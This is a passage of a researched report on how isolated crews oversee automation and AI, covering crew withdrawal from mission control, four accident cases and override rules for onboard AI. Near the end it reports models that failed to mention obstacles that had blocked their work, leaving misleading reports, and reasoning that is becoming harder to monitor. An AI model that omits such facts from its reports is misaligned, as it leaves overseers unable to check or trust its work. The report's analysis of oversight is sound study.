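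The men had a good reason to close themselves off, because they had found that they could solve problems themselves without harming the mission plan. But mission control sometimes knew too little about what was happening inside to make good decisions or give practical advice. Contact got worse during and after a simulated total loss of communication. When neither side could quickly confirm what the other thought, both relied on assumptions and grew more dissatisfied.

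The researchers looked for the same pattern in SIRIUS-19, in which three women and three men spent 120 days in the same chambers. For most of the stay, messages took five minutes each way, but during the first and last ten days the crew could phone mission control without a delay. They made 320 calls totaling 11 hours in the first ten days, and 34 calls totaling an hour and 17 minutes in the last ten. Delay can't directly explain that drop, because calls weren't delayed in either period.

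Video messages also fell, from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week at the end. Many were routine, since each crew member recorded one for each morning and evening planning conference. If all six did so every day, these made up 84 messages a week, and the rest would have fallen from about 116 to between 31 and 36, a drop of roughly 70%. The crew also mentioned problems and made requests significantly less often.

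This is good evidence that the crew said less, but much weaker evidence that it withheld anything. People have many questions when they move into a new place and fewer once they know how it works. Supolkina and colleagues themselves suggest that the crew had adapted, and note that a simulated station needs less technical maintenance than a real one. Suppose a crew has 20 problems in the first month and reports 15, then has eight in the fourth month and reports six. Its reports have fallen by 60%, but it is still reporting three-quarters of its problems. Researchers would need an independent list of the crew's problems to distinguish closing from adaptation. The best evidence that useful information went missing is that mission control had difficulty advising the Mars-500 crew.

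In both simulations, the crews contacted mission control more around a simulated landing halfway through. *During the Long Way to Mars*, whose first author was one of the six men in Mars-500, describes a similar pattern in mood. Two or three months of enthusiasm gave way to monotony and low spirits, which lifted as the landing approached. The drop in contact was therefore reversible, at least when something exciting happened. A crew would probably still report a fire, but it might not report that the AI's diagnoses had become slightly worse over several months.

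The people who most need help may also be the least likely to ask. In the SIRIUS experiments, participants with medium anxiety made no requests of mission control and voiced no criticism, while those with low anxiety did both. This result is tentative because the two experiments had only 12 participants. In Mars-500, one man had the highest stress ratings and the worst sleep, and *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* reports that only his performance on a vigilance test was impaired. The researchers knew this because they regularly tested all six men. On a mission without such tests, outsiders might learn about problems like his only if the person affected or a crewmate told them.

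### Blaming mission control

Space psychologists also discuss *displacement*, in which crew members take out their tension with each other on people outside. This makes some sense, since an astronaut has to live with the commander for the next two years but can complain about mission control without causing conflict on board.

The National Academies describe two cases in which tension within a crew may have been redirected at ground control. The Soviet cosmonaut Valentin Lebedev described most of his contacts with ground control negatively. The American astronaut Jerry Linenger, on the Russian station Mir, became so frustrated with controllers in both countries that he stopped communicating with them after the first month. But Linenger complained of poor communication and little support, and he may have been right. Neither case shows that the anger began within the crew.

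A proper test would measure tension within the crew and the crew's opinion of mission control every week. If displacement is real, that opinion should worsen after tension rises, even when mission control hasn't changed its behavior. Without that comparison, it is easy to mistake a justified complaint for a psychological symptom, and mission control might have its own reasons to prefer the psychological explanation.

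The SIRIUS-19 results suggest that a crew can withdraw from outside contact even when it has little internal tension to displace onto outsiders. While the crew's messages were declining, its cohesion at work, measured by whom members preferred to work with, rose from 0.56 to 0.67 (out of 1). Its cohesion in leisure time, however, fell after the simulated landing. Karasinski and colleagues also cite a study in the same Moscow facility in which communication delay had little effect on how united crew members felt with mission control. That feeling may instead have declined with time, especially after the midpoint.

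Displacement therefore has weaker support here than psychological closing, but the two could still reinforce each other. A crew that blames mission control for its bad mood has another reason not to consult it, and the onboard AI may become the only adviser everyone still listens to. The crew could also direct its tension at the AI, and might then reject good advice from it.

### Losing the appeal before losing the link

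The condition for outside appeal given earlier, 2*d* + *a* < *t*, assumes that the crew asks as soon as the problem begins. If it waits for a time *w* first, the condition becomes:

*w* + 2*d* + *a* < *t*

Suppose a coolant leak will become dangerous in seven days, a message and its reply take 40 minutes to travel, and engineers need two days to work out an answer. The crew can wait almost five days before asking. If it spends six days trying to fix the leak alone, it loses its outside appeal even with a working radio, because the engineers no longer have enough time to work out an answer.

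Silence can also increase *a*. Engineers who haven't heard about the last three months of small faults will need longer to understand the new one, and may have to send questions back. Each question adds another 40 minutes. In this example, the crew's habits matter more than the signal's travel time.

Small faults matter most with an AI teammate, because outsiders can add up reports of them and notice that the system is getting worse. If a crew stops mentioning odd recommendations that did no harm, it loses this outside check on trust drift long before it faces an emergency. This is an inference from how crews talked to mission control, since none of these studies tracked what crews reported about an AI.

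### How often crews have needed experts on the ground

NASA's records suggest that a crew that solves most of its problems alone still needs Earth more often than it might reasonably conclude. In *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, Wu, Parisi and colleagues used mission reports and other published accounts to count faults that were both unexpected by the people involved and potentially serious. An engineer classed a fault as significant if it affected a critical system such as life support, used up an essential resource, or had no ready procedure and could quickly do harm.

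By that standard, the space station had 33 significant incidents between 2002 and 2019. The 11 crewed Apollo missions had 35, out of 362 faults of all kinds. That is about three per flight, and no flight lasted two weeks. A new spacecraft may therefore need expert help far more often than the station's average of 1.7 times a year, although Apollo's technology is a poor guide to a modern vehicle. The station also had most of its high-priority faults early on, with more than 65% of those between 2000 and 2018 occurring by 2006.

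Buckland and colleagues infer from figures like these that even missions shorter than 30 days have a greater than 10% chance of a serious malfunction or error. NASA gives a high rating to the risk that a crew will be unable to cope, both on Mars missions and during stays of more than 30 days at the Moon. If urgent faults occurred independently at the station's average rate, a three-year mission would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all (*e*^−5.1 ≈ 0.006).

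The count can't show how many of those faults a crew could not have handled alone. Station crews rely on the ground partly because NASA gives the ground most of the data. Astronauts with the same data, better training and a capable AI could solve some of the problems themselves. But a crew on the way to Mars would not have the station's supply flights, so a fault that was merely urgent in Earth orbit might be fatal.

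Apollo 12 shows what an expert can add. Lightning hit the rocket twice in its first minute of flight, and alarms in the cabin indicated that the electrical power system had failed completely. Mission control at first suspected the power system too. Then one flight controller, who had happened to see the same jumbled numbers in an earlier test, recognised the pattern. The fault was in the equipment that processed the instrument signals. The crew switched it to its secondary power source, and the readings came back.

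On Apollo 12, as in the scrubber case, people had to work out whether a machine was failing or only its instruments were. An AI with all the old test records might well recognise the pattern in the readings faster than a person. But the crew would have only the AI's judgement to go on, whereas on Apollo 12 other specialists could have questioned the controller.

Most alarms don't need urgent expert diagnosis. According to NASA's 2025 slides, the space station averages 29 alarms a year that require immediate action by the crew or the ground. That is about 17 for each incident that needs such a diagnosis, although one incident can set off many alarms. A crew could handle many alarms successfully and lose the habit of asking for help by the time it faces one it can't handle.

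### An appeal from SANAE IV

The 2025 complaint from South Africa's SANAE IV base shows how an appeal to the outside works. *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (Sunday Independent, 2025) gives the government department's timeline. The department said all was in order when the supply ship left for Antarctica on 1 February. It received the report of an assault on 27 February.

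A team member sent an email pleading for help, which ABC News quotes in part. They described behaviour that had "escalated" and were afraid of becoming the next victim. The department says it started the remote mediation immediately. According to RNZ (2025), the accused man agreed to further psychological evaluation, showed remorse and was willing to follow recommendations.

The first response was quick, by the department's account, but resolving the dispute took much longer. Mediation was still going on when the department made its public statement on 17 March, 18 days after receiving the report. Outsiders could listen, assess the man and put pressure on him to behave, so the person who wrote the email could appeal to them about how to deal with him over the coming weeks. But they couldn't physically protect anyone if he attacked that night.

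The appeal also depended on a channel that didn't run through the accused man or require the whole team to agree. A crew member who thinks the commander is ignoring the AI's mistakes would need a similar channel. The complaint came less than four weeks after the ship sailed, and at that stage the crews in Moscow were still telling mission control a good deal. Someone in the eighth month of a winter might have the same email account but no longer think of using it.

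## Accidents and near misses: crews that followed or overrode automation

In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged an automated warning of American missile launches to be false. Crews in three well-documented accidents had much less opportunity to step in. The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a reliable navigation system until the ship ran aground. A commander on the Mir space station had to steer a cargo craft by hand without knowing its speed. A Patriot missile crew had about a minute to decide whether an allied aircraft was an enemy missile.

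### The *Royal Majesty*, 1995

The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. On the evening of 10 June its officers believed they were in the shipping lanes that lead to Boston, but they were about 17 nautical miles (31 km) too far west. At 10.25 p.m. the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official US investigation, traces the ship's navigation error to a GPS antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and doesn't correct for wind or current. The receiver, in a chart room behind the officers' main console, chirped for one second and displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change. For more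 than 33 hours, the radar map showed the ship on its planned route while wind and sea pushed it off course at about half a mile an hour.

Two safeguards should have caught this, but they added little because both depended on the same data. An alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, the two always agreed. The captain also had his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS.

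The officers had good evidence on the bridge that the GPS position was wrong. A second receiver, which used radio signals from land, gave the correct position when they checked it after the grounding. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of three metres, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the ship ran aground. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the shipping lanes, but it was probably a different buoy. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye, and he didn't tell the master that he hadn't confirmed it.

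The lookouts told the second officer about a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report and did nothing. The master came to the bridge after the lookouts had seen the lights, but nobody mentioned them to him. The master asked twice whether the second officer had seen the next buoy, and the second officer said yes, although he hadn't. The second officer later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

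Fear of the master or confidence in the GPS could explain that answer. Either way, the master asked a good question, but the answer came from the GPS he was trying to check. A commander who asks a crewmate whether the AI's diagnosis looks right could have the same problem.

The officers could have asked the Coast Guard for help, but they didn't know that anything was wrong. People on a fishing boat did notice. At 8.42 p.m. they radioed a cruise ship at the *Royal Majesty*'s true position, intending to say that large cruise ships did not usually go there. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the call, but thought it reasonable that he didn't respond. The call didn't sound urgent, and because it gave a position about 17 miles from where he believed he was, it would have sounded like a message for another ship.

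Popular accounts have added causes that the investigation did not support. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* lists fatigue among the causes and says someone stepped on the cable. The NTSB ruled out fatigue because the second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and napped for two hours before this one. It could not determine why the cable failed. BoatTest also refers to the loss of the vessel, but the ship was carrying passengers again two weeks later.

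Routine success and limited training explain more of the officers' reliance on the GPS. It had worked well for about three years, and investigators thought the officers may have stopped seeing a need to check it against a second source. The second officer had joined the ship on 1 May and learned the system in three weeks on the job, with no test. He had probably seen very few malfunctions.

### Mir, 1997

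The collision at the Russian space station Mir was a failure of manual control, because mission control had turned off the automatic docking system. Uncrewed Progress cargo craft normally docked using a Ukrainian-made radar system that had become very expensive. Mission control wanted to test whether a cosmonaut could bring one in by remote control from several kilometres away. Cosmonauts had previously taken over only within about 200 metres.

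On 25 June the commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, had to judge the craft's approach from a television picture sent by its camera. In NASA's *Collision and Recovery* he recalls that the station looked very much like the clouds below it. During an attempt in March the picture had failed and the craft had narrowly missed Mir. Controllers suspected interference from the radar, so this time they switched the radar off, which left him without readings of distance and speed. His crewmates, the flight engineer Aleksandr Lazutkin and the American astronaut Michael Foale, were supposed to measure the distance with a hand-held laser, but they couldn't find the craft from the windows.

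*Collision in Space*, an analysis of the human factors, reports that the craft was closing at an estimated 6.5 metres per second, instead of the planned 5, when Tsibliyev took over. He realised it was too fast only about a minute before impact, when it was roughly 250 metres away. It hit the Spektr module at about 3 metres per second and punctured the hull.

The commander, Tsibliyev, had doubts himself. According to *All Heaven in a Rage* (Burrough, 1998), he told Lazutkin over dinner the night before that the test was dangerous. Lazutkin, who was on his first spaceflight and looked up to him, answered that the engineers needed the test and that Tsibliyev could do it. Tsibliyev outranked everyone on board, but his superiors on the ground had already decided to go ahead.

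He also had reason to expect little sympathy from them. Five days earlier, when he complained that a sleep experiment was keeping him awake, the flight director had put a general on the line to reprimand him. The doctors could have stopped the docking test on psychological grounds, but a deputy flight director told Burrough that they were under pressure to approve it. The cosmonauts' bonuses depended on finishing their planned work. NASA was not much of a check either, because its officials knew few details of the test. Its inspector general told the House Committee on Science that some employees feared for their careers if they spoke frankly about Mir (*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Spaceflight, Part I*, 1997).

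Tsibliyev therefore had a working radio and days in which to object, but he could appeal only to the people who wanted the test. Outside appeal protects a crew only if someone outside is willing to reconsider. During the approach he could not appeal even to them, because the plan was for him to fly all but about the last 50 metres out of contact with the ground.

Fatigue probably contributed. By his own count, Tsibliyev had two days off in four months, and he had slept badly for weeks. He had also not practised on a docking simulator for four months. But a rested pilot might have failed too. When other cosmonauts later tried a similar approach in a simulator, some missed the docking port and others hit the station. The only one who braked successfully had partly ignored the instructions. *Collision in Space* cautions that many of these simulations made the craft harder to control than it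 probably was on the day.

The official explanations conflicted. The Associated Press reported that a commission had found "beyond any doubt" that the two cosmonauts caused the crash. In The Irish Times' *Overwork led to `Mir' problems, report says*, the head of a Russian commission named overwork and insufficient training as key factors and said its report did not blame the commander. Energia, the company that ran the station, put most of the blame on Tsibliyev for braking late and not correcting the craft's sideways drift. But in *Valery Ryumin's Comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)*, Ryumin (1997) also conceded on Energia's behalf that ground staff had relied on earlier successes and had agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation. Energia had an obvious interest in where the blame fell. A crew error was the last step in the accident, but calling it "pilot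 error" leaves out the decision to make Tsibliyev fly without range data.

The crew handled another disagreement well a few minutes later. Air was escaping, and Lazutkin began clearing cables from the hatch to Spektr to seal it off. Foale thought the leak was somewhere else. If he was right, closing that hatch would leave them with less air and the leak still open. Burrough writes that Foale considered physically stopping Lazutkin but instead asked him why he was closing off Spektr. Lazutkin replied that he had seen the craft hit it, and Foale helped him. They closed the hatch about 11 minutes after the impact, roughly 17 minutes before they would have had to abandon the station.

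This exchange is encouraging for the fourth astronaut in the scrubber case, because one direct observation settled the matter at once. The dialogue needs some caution, because Burrough's article is an excerpt from his book on Mir, which *Collision in Space* describes as using the "poetic license of historical fiction". But the same analysis confirms that Lazutkin saw the impact and that this was how the crew knew which module to seal.

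### The Patriot batteries, 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* explains that the battery had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore believed they were the target.

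The evidence available to the operators supported the computer's classification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal, and the Tornado did not answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reports a suspected power failure in that equipment, though it had seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working normally. The criteria for the classification were also wide, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), so an aircraft coming in to land could meet them.

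Other units had better evidence because they had a wider picture of who was flying, but the battery had a problem with its communications equipment and was working on its own. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the battery had 60 seconds to decide. The signal delay in the earlier condition for outside appeal was practically zero here, but the short decision time and poor communications still left the battery about as cut off as a crew near Mars.

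The published findings point to the classification criteria, the rules on when to fire, and training, and don't suggest that rank or fatigue played a large part. The Register (2004) reports that the inquiry portrayed the crew as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The British board of inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been the right choice, but it could have killed the crew if the aircraft had really been a missile.

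People decided to fire, although some descriptions of the case suggest that a machine fired by itself. FlightGlobal says that the system was in "autonomous mode", which meant that the battery was operating without its usual links to other units. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises the American investigation, which found that the crew had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent. Since the crew did what the army had trained them to do, more obedience would not have saved the Tornado, but more scepticism might have if they had been willing to take the risk of not firing.

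A second FlightGlobal (2004) article lists two more mistakes in the days after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. On 25 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it, and on 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. Students in the laboratory became warier of an aid after seeing it fail, but the error at one Patriot battery did not prevent another 11 days later. The second crew may have only heard about the first error, not seen it, or had too little time to learn from it.

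### Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in charge of the shift at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. A siren sounded, and the computer reported that satellites had detected the launch of an American nuclear missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

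In interviews years later, Petrov gave several reasons for reporting the alarm as false. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He was also an engineer who knew how it worked. Ground radars showed nothing, although this was weak evidence at first because they could detect missiles only later in flight. Even so, he said he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even.

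Petrov could telephone his superiors immediately, but this gave him little outside appeal because they depended on his centre to tell them whether the warning was real. Nobody in the room outranked him, so he didn't have to persuade a local commander before reporting his judgement. It is hard to say how fatigue affected him, but the siren at least meant that he didn't have to notice the warning unprompted, which is where sleepy people did worst in the laboratory.

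Petrov had no button to launch Soviet missiles and no authority to order a launch, although popular accounts say he refused to press one. His job was to assess the warning and report it to people who would advise the Soviet leadership. Nobody knows what the leadership would have done if he had called the warning genuine. His decision still mattered a great deal, because it meant they didn't have to decide within a few minutes on the basis of a false report.

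### Why Petrov had more room to object

The computer presented Petrov with one startling claim, which he had independent reasons to doubt, and he could reject it by holding back. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers never faced a comparable moment. Each hour the display showed them what they expected to see, and doing nothing meant following the machine. An AI teammate that acts by itself would put a crew in the same position as the ship's officers.

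Whether people believe an alarm also depends on what they already expect. Petrov had reason to doubt his, because a surprise attack with five missiles was very unlikely and a false alarm from a new system was not. The Patriot crew were at war and had good reason to expect missiles. If Petrov had been in charge of that battery, the same habit of asking what was most likely might have led him to fire.

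The override also failed at different steps in these cases. On the ship, the lookouts reported what they noticed, but the officer in charge did not connect their reports with a GPS error. Tsibliyev saw the danger but had no realistic way to persuade the people who had ordered the test, and then he could not do the job by hand. The Patriot crew had little information that would reveal the error. Telling crews about Petrov might give a junior member the courage to speak, but it would not have given the ship's officers a second source for their position or given Tsibliyev a reading of the craft's speed.

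### What accident reports leave out

Investigators choose cases because of how they ended. If Petrov really thought the odds were even, he would have made the same decision on the same evidence had the missiles been real, and the case would now be an example of reckless distrust. His account also comes mostly from interviews he gave after he knew he had been right.

Choosing cases by outcome can badly distort an estimate of how often people catch errors. Suppose automated systems give crews 1,000 wrong recommendations, and the crews reject 950 of them. The other 50 cause accidents. Someone investigates every accident, but people write up only 2% of the successful rejections, or 19. Anyone reading the files would find 19 successes in 69 cases, a rate of 28%, when the true rate is 95%. Real files have the same bias, and nobody knows how large it is.

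Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, points out that investigators who call a crew's monitoring "inadequate" in accident reports usually have no record of where the pilots were looking. They infer poor monitoring from the fact that the crew missed something. A 1994 NTSB review found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents involving flight crews, but that figure means little unless we know how often crews on safe flights monitor in the same way.

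Jarvis tracked the eyes of 17 two-pilot Boeing 737 crews as they flew normal arrivals in a simulator. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked at the main attitude display, which shows the aircraft's pitch and bank, for 48 seconds out of 375, compared with 213 when flying by hand. The second pilot's time on that display also fell, from 59 seconds to 40, and both pilots looked more at the navigation display. Because ordinary crews can leave this gap in their monitoring on uneventful flights, an investigator who found it after a crash might mistake it for the cause.

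Witness testimony is not a reliable substitute for recordings. The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with the second receiver at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off course, and the NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking. He may have remembered his usual practice instead of what he did that day.

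Incident databases can fill part of the gap. Pilots and others voluntarily report problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and many of those flights ended safely because someone noticed the problem in time. But researchers have often used the reports to study what went wrong. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an analysis of 143 of these incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem, most often because another task had distracted the pilot. Researchers could learn more about successful overrides by sorting the same reports by who caught the error and how. They still couldn't calculate a success rate, because nobody reports every error they catch or knows about the ones they missed.

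The AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm involving AI and automated systems, includes the Tornado shootdown. The entry's heading attributes the missile to the US Air Force, although the battery belonged to the Army. The database is unlikely to contain many cases in which a crew avoided harm by rejecting a bad recommendation. The most useful record for oversight would log every recommendation that a crew questioned, including those where the AI turned out to be right, because omitting those would make people who override too often look good.

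The machines in these four cases were also much simpler than present AI, and none could explain its output or answer an objection. An AI on the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge might have compared the two receivers and raised the alarm on the first afternoon. But if it had relied on the same bad position, it could have given the second officer a persuasive reason for the red lights and for the missing buoy, which he explained away on his own.

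## AI now placed with remote teams, and the rules on overriding it

The AI assistants that space agencies are testing advise people, who then decide what to do. Some ships and experimental satellites act without approval. Four sets of rules cover parts of this field, and all of them give people some way to override the machine. The new international code for autonomous ships deals most directly with tired supervisors and lost contact. None of the four sets' override provisions covers a junior crew member who disagrees with a commander about the AI.

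### What the systems may do without approval

Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, notes that developers of many kinds of AI assumed fast communications and frequent human oversight, neither of which a distant crew can count on. NASA and Google have built the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant for such crews. Kelly (2025), in *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, describes it as a proof of concept that could help astronauts diagnose and treat symptoms when they can't talk to a doctor on Earth. It supports a designated medical officer, who makes the decisions. Red Hat, a software company that backs the tool used to run the assistant, says the assistant runs on a local computer, so it would keep working if the link to Earth failed.

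In early trials, Google and NASA scored the assistant with a method that medical schools use to examine students' clinical skills. Kelly, a Google vice president, writes that the results "showed promise for reliable diagnoses" but gives no accuracy figure. *NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology* (Le, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the team had connected an ultrasound scanner and shown that the system could provide diagnoses in real time during a simulated space mission. Neither account describes a test of whether the person using the assistant caught its mistakes.

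Medical advice may be harder for a crew to oversee than advice about a scrubber. Several astronauts may understand the life-support system, but perhaps only one has much medical training, and that person could be the patient. If the AI tells an untrained crewmate where to hold a scanner's probe and then interprets the image, the crewmate has no independent way to check the diagnosis.

China's Tiangong space station has had a language model on board since mid-2025. China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong* describes Wukong AI as a question-and-answer system that runs on its own hardware, which a cargo craft delivered. China Daily (2025) reports that two crew members asked it for the work schedule a day before a spacewalk. It replied with links and guidance, and one of them called the content "highly comprehensive". The crew member was praising how much the answer covered and may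 not have checked whether it was right. The links make checking easier because the crew can open the original document. If nobody opens it, the crew could miss a step during the spacewalk because the AI left it out.

BOOM's *China Deploys AI Chatbot Wukong to Support Space Missions* mentions a second Wukong module on the ground, for deeper analysis. Tiangong is in Earth orbit, so its crew can also consult mission control. A crew travelling to Mars with the same arrangement would have only the onboard module in an emergency.

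Systems at sea can have more freedom. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code). Fully crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, but a growing number are completing successful trials, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The Code also covers ships with people on board where software runs some functions.

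The full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). An autonomous navigation system may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not be able to use or change it until the master, the person in command, has approved it. After that, the system can follow the route and steer around other ships without further approval. The master therefore makes one deliberate decision, after which the ship follows the system unless someone intervenes, as was the case for the officers of the *Royal Majesty*.

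The US Air Force Research Laboratory has given software similar freedom in simulated satellites. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that decides how a satellite should move while inspecting another. A second program checks each action and changes any that would break safety limits. A person on the ground sets those limits and can override the network by sending scripted commands.

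The operator's display shows both the action the network selected and the action the satellite took. This could help prevent trust drift, because errors are easy to miss when a safety program corrects them. An operator who sees ten corrections in a week knows that the network is less reliable than the satellite's smooth flight suggests. Hobbs and colleagues left studies of real operators to future work, so it is unknown whether operators would pay attention to this part of the display.

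They also found that a network trained with the safety program depended on it in risky situations and did not learn to fly safely by itself, unless training penalised the network each time the program stepped in. An operator who switched off the program to gain more control might then make the satellite less safe.

### What users do as they get used to an AI agent

There is much better data on programmers than on isolated crews. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions between people and AI agents. Many involved Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically.

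New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* describes this as a change of method, from reviewing each action to stepping in only when needed.

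That could be a better way to supervise. Someone who has to approve every harmless action may stop reading the requests, and would do better to save their attention for the actions that matter. Interrupting one turn in 11 is also good evidence against the simplest kind of complacency, which is to stop watching altogether.

But experienced users may interrupt more often without catching more mistakes. New users have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which more goes wrong. And people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, in which case part of the difference comes from who kept using it.

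Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 50 of 1,000 turns, and an experienced user interrupts 90 times. If 45 of those interruptions each stop a mistake, five mistakes get through, compared with 35 if only 15 do, but the log would contain 90 interruptions in both cases.

Approval rates have the same weakness. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they were rubber-stamping. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect supervisor would have approved 93%, but so would someone who refused 7% at random and let through about 93% of the harmful ones.

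The length of the agent's unsupervised work doesn't settle the question either. Over three months, the longest-running sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were gradually extending their trust. In the extract in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the researchers conclude that people give the models less freedom than they can handle, but caution that some users may have changed the default settings to suit themselves. If the researchers are right, trust was still catching up with the models' abilities. But a model that can finish one long task may still fail at the next. To tell drift from good supervision, researchers would need to know which actions were wrong and what share of those the users stopped.

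The new method may suit an isolated crew badly, even if it works well for programmers. Reviewing each action gives a person something specific to question. In the laboratory, sleepy people still did this fairly well, but they were worse at noticing trouble without a prompt. A crew that switched from approving each action to stepping in only when needed would therefore rely on the kind of checking that fatigue seems to harm more.

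Programmers can also often test the agent's work and undo it. A crew may be able to restart a scrubber after a mistaken shutdown, but it can't recover the lost time. It could reasonably let an AI reschedule experiments without approval but require approval for every change to the air supply. Overall counts of approvals and interruptions would not show whether a crew had made sensible choices about which actions need approval.

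### How present models change the task

Students in the life-support experiments could look up every reading they needed to check the aid's diagnosis. A current AI model can investigate the fault, do much of the repair and write a report, so the crew has to judge the report as well as the diagnosis.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Suppose the crew asks its AI to test the suspect flow sensor, but a stuck valve prevents the test. The AI reports only that the available readings still point to a failed scrubber. That may be true, but three of the crew will probably think the sensor passed a test that never took place. It would look as if the AI had answered the fourth astronaut's doubt.

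The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), finds that the reasoning of the most advanced models is becoming less visible. An astronaut who could read the AI's reasoning might notice that it had assumed the sensor was accurate. Without that text, the crew can still ask for an explanation, but the explanation might leave out that assumption.

More capable models will probably make fewer wrong diagnoses, and a crew may be safer with one even if it is harder to supervise. The remaining mistakes are likely to be hard for the crew to spot, such as a plausible but wrong diagnosis of a fault that isn't on the emergency chart. Practice at catching a simple aid's obvious errors may therefore prepare a crew poorly to supervise a current model.

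### Which rules apply, and when

| Rule | What people must be able to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Disregard, reverse or stop a high-risk AI system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| NASA's human-rating rules for deep space | Override high-level automation by hand, unless the switch itself would cause a catastrophe | Issued in 2024 |
| IMO's MASS Code | Take control from an autonomous system at once | Voluntary since July 2026, with a binding version due in 2032 |
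| US Directive 3000.09 | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | In force since January 2023 |

In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI through an amending law, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products or serving as their safety components. Article 14 will cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, and a crew's isolation doesn't by itself put its AI in that class.

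The MASS Code covers cargo ships, so it would not have applied to the *Royal Majesty*, a passenger ship. It also excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, which could include a state-owned polar supply ship. According to IMO's timetable, governments will try out the voluntary version, adopt a binding one by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers only weapons, so it would not apply to an AI that controlled the air in a submarine. It calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no single level suits every weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in June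 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the same standard into law.

The Pentagon is planning to organise its use of such systems. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that officials had set deadlines for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

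These rules leave large gaps. For example, an AI that managed the heating and power at an Antarctic station might not fall under any of the four.

### Whether the supervisor is rested

Under the MASS Code, there should be enough people on a ship or in its remote control centre to avoid fatigue and allow sufficient rest. Companies should design watchkeeping duties so that people stay attentive, and should consider "emotional pressure" and stress. These are sensible answers to the kind of overwork Tsibliyev faced on Mir.

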